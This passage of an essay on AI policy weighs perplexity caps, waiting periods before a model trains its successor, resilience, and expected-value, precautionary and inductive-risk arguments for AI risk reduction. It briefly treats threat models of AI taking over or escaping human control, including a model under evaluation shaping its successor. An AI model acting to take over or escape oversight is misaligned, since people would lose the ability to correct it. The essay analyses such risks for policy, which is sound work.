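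OpenAI's own graph shows the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on the graph, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss. A limit just below GPT-5.2's loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable overall. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

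Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. The effect might be smaller, since companies under a cap would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning.

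How much this matters depends on transfer. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming improves most other skills, AI could become generally superhuman while its perplexity stayed the same. If those gains stay narrow, broad improvement has to come mainly from pretraining or from training each skill directly, and perplexity would reflect at least the gains from pretraining. A perplexity limit would therefore be least reliable if transfer is broad, which is also when there would be the least time to react.

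A limit on perplexity is unusual because companies would gain by making their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was an honest choice.

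Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, a store of improvements that companies have discovered but not used. If researchers keep finding better training methods during the limit, a company could make up much of the lost progress soon after the limit ends, or a rival could steal the methods and use them immediately. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same concern.

They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. In their view, overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and companies could extend an incomplete standard to cover other kinds of training. But they concede that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the limit would fail at its main purpose unless companies also restricted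 reinforcement learning.

Combining several measures would catch more of what perplexity misses, but would also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 40% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, acting when any test gives a warning would miss only 6% of dangerous models, but would wrongly flag 27% of safe ones. Three tests that all used easily checked tasks would miss many of the same models, so at least one should use judgement tasks graded by people.

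### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a commitment that depends less on a measure of capability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

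Anthropic's wait begins when a new frontier model is finished, which is easier to observe than general capability. The proposed law would still need a way to decide when a model is "much stronger". The wait also applies when a mistake could be hardest to reverse, as a model that nobody has fully tested begins to shape its successor. Waiting then is a good use of option value because evaluators learn more before the company takes the risky step.

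Fourteen days is short for this purpose. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which would fit in a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. A 14-day wait would also slow development only modestly. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days and each one depended fully on the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 75-day wait by 63%. In practice, the delay would be smaller because the company could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

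### Measures that need no date

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose relying less on forecasts and triggers. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes society. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is more resilient to cyberattacks, whether or not the attacker used AI.

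Resilience is useful even if very capable AI is decades away, because hospitals already lose access to their computers. Suppose that, in the official's original choice, preparing brings 4 units of everyday benefit no matter when AI arrives. Its net cost then falls from 10 to 6, and the threshold for acting now falls from 17% to 10%, which is low enough for Carla to act as well.

But resilience may not protect people well enough against AI far more capable than anything they have dealt with. If it prevented only half of the 60-unit loss, the threshold would rise to 20%, even counting the everyday benefits. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, and someone who agrees with them can reasonably make resilience the main defence. Someone who thinks AI could outdo people at nearly everything by 2028 would need other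 precautions too. Hospital staff can practise working without computers, but they have no way to practise for an opponent that plans better than they do.

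## Whether unequal stakes justify putting risk reduction first

An official who prepares for AI that never arrives wastes some money. One who fails to prepare for AI that does arrive might help to cause a disaster that nobody can undo. When one kind of mistake costs far more than the opposite mistake, the consequences are asymmetric, and many people conclude that reducing the risk should come first. Their argument has four premises:

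1. AI with general capability may arrive soon.
2. If it does, it could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction.
3. Measures taken now would make that catastrophe less likely.
4. Those measures cost far less than the catastrophe would.

The conclusion is that these measures should take priority over other goals, even if early arrival is unlikely. Bostrom (2013) gave an influential version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, writing that on many theories of value "even relatively small reductions in net existential risk have enormous expected value". An existential risk is one that threatens the entire future of humanity. Bostrom (2026) described and opposed a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people who want to halt AI ask whether it is irresponsible "to expose our entire species to even a 1-in-10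 chance of annihilation".

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the measure, r the share of that chance the measure removes, L the loss and C the cost. Without the measure, the average loss is pL. With it, the average loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost C. The measure is therefore worth taking if

p × r × L > C

If C is 1, r is 0.1 and L is 1,000, the threshold for p is 1%. p is the chance of a catastrophe, which is lower than the chance that very capable AI arrives. If someone puts the chance of arrival at 20%, and the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 5%, their p is exactly 1%.

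A measure that passes this test is worth taking, but it doesn't necessarily deserve priority. If a vaccination programme would produce 3 units of benefit for the same 1 unit of money, the AI measure is the better use only if p exceeds 3%.

The measure could also do harm. Suppose it has a 20% chance of backfiring, perhaps by pushing AI development into secret laboratories, and that this would raise the risk by a fifth instead of cutting it by a tenth. On average, the measure then removes only 4% of the risk (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2), and the threshold rises to 2.5%. If the chance of backfiring is 40%, the measure raises the risk by 2% on average, and no value of p can justify it. A larger L increases the expected harm, so higher stakes strengthen the case against a measure this likely to backfire.

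### Expected value

People defend putting risk reduction first in three main ways, and the objections affect them differently. In a 2013 article, Bostrom multiplied probabilities by stakes, as the rule does, with a very large L. He estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

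This calculation depends on ethics as well as on AI. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead identified four questions that decide the result: whether it matters that people exist in the future, whether each further period of flourishing adds less value, whether to discount future benefits, and whether to maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He defended the answers that favour reducing existential risk. But even people who accept them may not have to put risk reduction first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have a similar expected value.

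### Precaution

A precautionary principle is a rule for guarding against serious harm before there is proof of it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many ways to make this idea precise. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

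Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them, but it is a poor rule in general. Suppose building an AI system gains 100 units if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, while not building it changes nothing. Maximin forbids building it even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Under the expected-value rule, building it is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 9%.

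Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, therefore limited maximin to special conditions, most of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and find the worst outcomes of the rejected options unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

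Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, agrees that regulators sometimes have no basis for assigning a probability, and gives the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years as an example. But he points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's conditions require that people care little about the gains they give up. A halt to AI development doesn't meet them, because most people care about a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Requiring companies to guard their models against theft might meet them, because it gives up very little. Sunstein also worries that maximin becomes trivial in such cases, since almost any rule would favour avoiding a catastrophe when that means giving up almost nothing.

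*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. It also shows how people can take a position between maximin and expected value, giving worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. For instance, someone might count a small chance of catastrophe double, which would lower the threshold in the first example from 1% to 0.5%.

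### How much evidence is enough

The remaining defence concerns what people should accept as true before they act. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because no hypothesis is completely certain, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that the amount should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

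Suppose that wrongly declaring an AI model safe costs M, and wrongly declaring it dangerous costs K. An evaluator who puts the chance of danger at p should treat the model as dangerous if pM is greater than (1 − p)K, so if

p > K/(K + M)

If M is 99 times K, the threshold is 1%. The same reasoning applies to statistical tests. Suppose 50 people attempt a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and 50 without it, and the model raises the true success rate from 10% to 30%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the experiment would miss this effect about one time in five. With a 20% limit, it would miss it about one time in 25. For a minor response, such as a second round of tests, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting.

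Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. That works if the probability is clear, but an evaluator has to make many choices before she has one, such as whether an ambiguous answer counts as a success. Critics of precaution also worry that lower standards for bad news will distort people's beliefs over time. Heather Douglas answers that the consequences of error should affect how much evidence people demand, but never what they take the evidence to show. An evaluator can publish the same result for everyone and still recommend further tests on weaker evidence than she would need to recommend a ban.

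### Probabilities that differ a hundredfold

The claim that AI may soon cause a catastrophe needs at least a rough probability, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody has one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids with physics, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory to predict it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The higher estimates among experts were at least 100 times the lower ones among superforecasters.

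A forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent record, so a good record on other questions is weak support for an estimate of a rare danger. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers they can't justify to those people.

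But a decision may not require an exact number. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which asks how likely a harm would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. These are invented measures against a loss of 1,000:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | 0.05 | 2% | 0.25% |
| Six-month pause | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Indefinite halt | 100 | 50% | 20% |

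At either median from the tournament, the testing is worthwhile but the pause and the halt are not. An expert at the upper quartile, who gave extinction a 12% chance, would also support the pause. The disagreement about probabilities therefore matters a great deal for the pause, but not for the testing or the halt.

A reader of the essay also objected that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high.

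Their criticism applies at least as strongly to r, the share of the risk that a measure removes. Hardly anyone has measured how much a given safety measure reduces the chance of catastrophe. If outside testing removed 0.2% of the risk instead of 2%, its breakeven threshold would rise from 0.25% to 2.5%. Breakeven analysis shows which assumptions would justify a measure, but not whether there is evidence for them.

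### Precautions that could themselves be dangerous

Besides doubts about whether the measures would work, there is an older objection that precautions could themselves cause disasters. Sunstein wrote in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Building powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, but so could not building it, if a future pandemic killed billions of people whom AI could have saved. Neil Manson made a similar point in 2002 by comparing precaution with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. For all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe for that reason, and any precaution might conceivably cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent.

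Defenders of precaution reply that this objection works only against a version that responds to every conceivable harm. Most versions require a serious threat and some scientific reason to believe in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Daniel Steel's requirement that a version of the principle must not advise against the same precaution it recommends. These limits are enough to defend many environmental rules, but they help less with a halt to AI, because the dangers of AI and of going without it are both serious and at least somewhat credible. Choosing between them requires asking which is more likely, which is close to using the expected-value rule again.

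Martin Peterson went further in 2006 and offered a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Roughly, a rule that always prefers the lower chance of catastrophe conflicts with the reasonable view that a large enough benefit can justify a very slightly higher chance. Most people accept that view when they drive to see a friend. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects three of the proof's premises. Alan Randall objects that Peterson assumes people know all the possible outcomes and can at least compare their likelihoods, whereas precaution is meant for cases where they can't. Either way, the proof doesn't affect someone who relies on expected value, because that rule already allows such trade-offs.

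A more practical worry is that particular measures would backfire. Bostrom (2026) lists many ways a pause on AI could do this. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could exempt the military, shifting research to where there is less public oversight. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, allowing AI to advance suddenly once it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or require an enforcement system that a government could later use to control its citizens. Bostrom doesn't give probabilities for these outcomes, and some make others less likely, since a pause that drives research underground is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. But with so many ways to backfire, it is hard to assume that a pause would reduce the risk just because its supporters intend it to.

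### The lives that delay would cost

Even a pause that works as intended may do much more harm than reducing profits. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people now alive would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 more if they survive its launch, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. At that risk, a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

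That figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models the choice of when to launch. In the simplest version, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and s is how fast safety work reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5%, or 1 in 40, and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best plan is to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 19%. Starting from 20%, it is to wait eight months, and starting from 10%, to launch at once.

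These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that 2.5% of people die each year, which follows from a life expectancy of 40 years if everyone faces the same risk every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With 0.75% in the formula, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from 19% to about 6%.

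The other assumption is that only people already alive matter. A delay of a year or two does very little harm to future generations, but a catastrophe would prevent them from existing. If their combined lives are worth ten times as much as the long lives of the present population, and the death rate stays at 2.5%, waiting is worthwhile at any initial risk above about 2%. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that when future generations count, very long delays can be best if they make existential catastrophe less likely.

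In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to cite the paper's calculation as general support for acceleration, even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people but thinks that view could be part of a more plausible one. Bostrom also writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy.

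A more elaborate version of Bostrom's model supports caution much more strongly. It assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best policy is often to pause at that point for months or a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The waiting periods that Anthropic adopted and proposed in 2026 have a similar purpose but are much shorter. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, found something similar with a different model of AI's risks and economic benefits. The case for accepting a high risk weakened when the model allowed for a pause to do safety work and for economic growth without AI.

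C should include the deaths during a delay. If superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, which is very optimistic, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. The delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many existing people. This is a serious objection to long pauses that do little to improve safety. It doesn't apply to measures that don't delay AI, such as better security or research on how to monitor it.

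### How much the future adds

Suppose each century of human civilisation is worth 1 unit, and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then complete four more centuries on average, so the future would be worth an average of 4 units. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to 5, a gain of 1. If the risk were 1% per century, the future would be worth 99 units, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 100, also a gain of 1.

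The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of calculation to argue that the expected-value version exaggerates the stakes. If the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity will probably go extinct fairly soon even if it survives this one. Preventing extinction this century is then worth at most one century of civilisation, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

The usual reply is that humanity may be living through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 units, and removing the present risk gains 200. A superintelligence that people could control might cause such a drop by protecting them from other dangers. But anyone who multiplies today's risk by trillions of future lives is also assuming that risk will fall and stay low, and there is little evidence for this claim about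 the distant future.

A very large L creates another problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something much more valuable. Even if Pascal thinks there is only a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, the mugger can promise a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets. Someone who always maximises expected value, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, would then have to hand over the wallet.

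The best reply to the Pascal's mugging objection is that the argument about AI doesn't need tiny probabilities. Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, far higher than the yearly chance that a typical house burns down. One person's contribution may change that chance only very slightly, but contributions add up in a way that payments to muggers don't. If a donation removed a billionth of a 5% risk of everyone dying, it would save about 0.4 lives on average, counting only people now alive, and a billion equally effective donations would remove the whole risk. The objection does succeed against anyone who would put AI risk first even at a probability of one in a trillion because the future is so large.

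Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, avoid both problems by leaving future generations out of their case. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. In their view, democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would require reducing existential risk even at extreme cost to people alive today.

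### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, quantifies this more modest approach. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual economic output per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

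His model assumes that companies will develop AI in any case, and that there is a single chance of extinction, ten years from now. With spending x, that chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Over 10 million simulations with other assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, the average was 8.1%. The best amount was at least 1% of output in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending had little effect.

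The baseline result doesn't fit the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, even without economic growth. It would reduce the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. A 10% risk of extinction would then justify the 15.8%, and a 5% risk would justify 8.3%, the figure Jones gives for 0.5%. For the 1% risk in his baseline, the best amount to spend would be zero. His conclusion therefore holds for people who accept the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers he cites, which were 5% or 10% depending on the question. It doesn't hold for superforecasters, unless safety spending works considerably better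 than he assumes.

Jones had no data on how well spending on AI safety works, so he chose a wide range of values. A government's first billion dollars could go to neglected projects that reduce the risk far more per dollar than his formula allows. A country probably couldn't usefully spend 8% of its output on AI safety next year, because there aren't enough trained people to do the work.

### Cheap measures, a halt and the role of transfer

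The asymmetry argument is strongest for measures that cost little, don't delay AI's benefits and are unlikely to backfire, such as outside testing and protection against theft. All three defences support these measures, even for people who think catastrophe is improbable. An indefinite halt would give up enormous benefits and could easily backfire, so justifying it requires both a high probability of catastrophe and good evidence that the halt would work. Someone who believes superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can meet the first requirement, but unequal stakes alone can't replace either.

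How much does any of this depend on whether skill at mathematics and programming carries over to other work? In the expected-value version, transfer affects p. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything arrives, and apply this to the invented forecasts for Ana, who leans towards a lag, and Ben, who leans towards a plateau:

| | Chance of catastrophe by 2028 | Chance of catastrophe by 2040 |
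|---|---|---|
| Certain of broad transfer | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Ana | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Ben | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Certain of a plateau | 0.1% | 1.4% |

At the original 1% threshold, someone certain of broad transfer should clearly support a measure that protects people only until 2028, while someone certain of a plateau clearly should not. If the protection lasts until 2040, all four should support it. Whether narrow gains transfer therefore matters most when deciding on expensive measures whose benefits end soon.

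Some catastrophes don't require transfer. Jones gives the example of criminals who use AI with expert skill in biochemistry to design a virus worse than smallpox. Such a system could be hopeless at running a company or choosing research questions. People who expect a plateau can reasonably worry less about losing control of AI, but they still have reason to support measures against its misuse.

For maximin, it only matters whether broad transfer is a realistic possibility, and the experiments so far don't rule it out. But broad transfer would also make AI far more useful, so the more seriously people take the possibility of AI that could take over the world, the more seriously they should take the possibility of AI that could cure most diseases. That makes it harder for them to say they care little about the benefits a halt would give up.

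If the harm from a mistake determines how much evidence is needed, some measures need more evidence than others. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model's skill at programming has carried over to running long projects without supervision. Testing it on such projects might cause a loss of 1 unit if the skill has not carried over, and not testing it might cause a loss of 99 if it has, so she should order the tests at any probability above 1%. Halting the model's development might cause a loss of 100 units if the skill has not carried over, and letting it continue might cause a loss of 400 if it has, so she would need a probability above 20% to recommend a halt.
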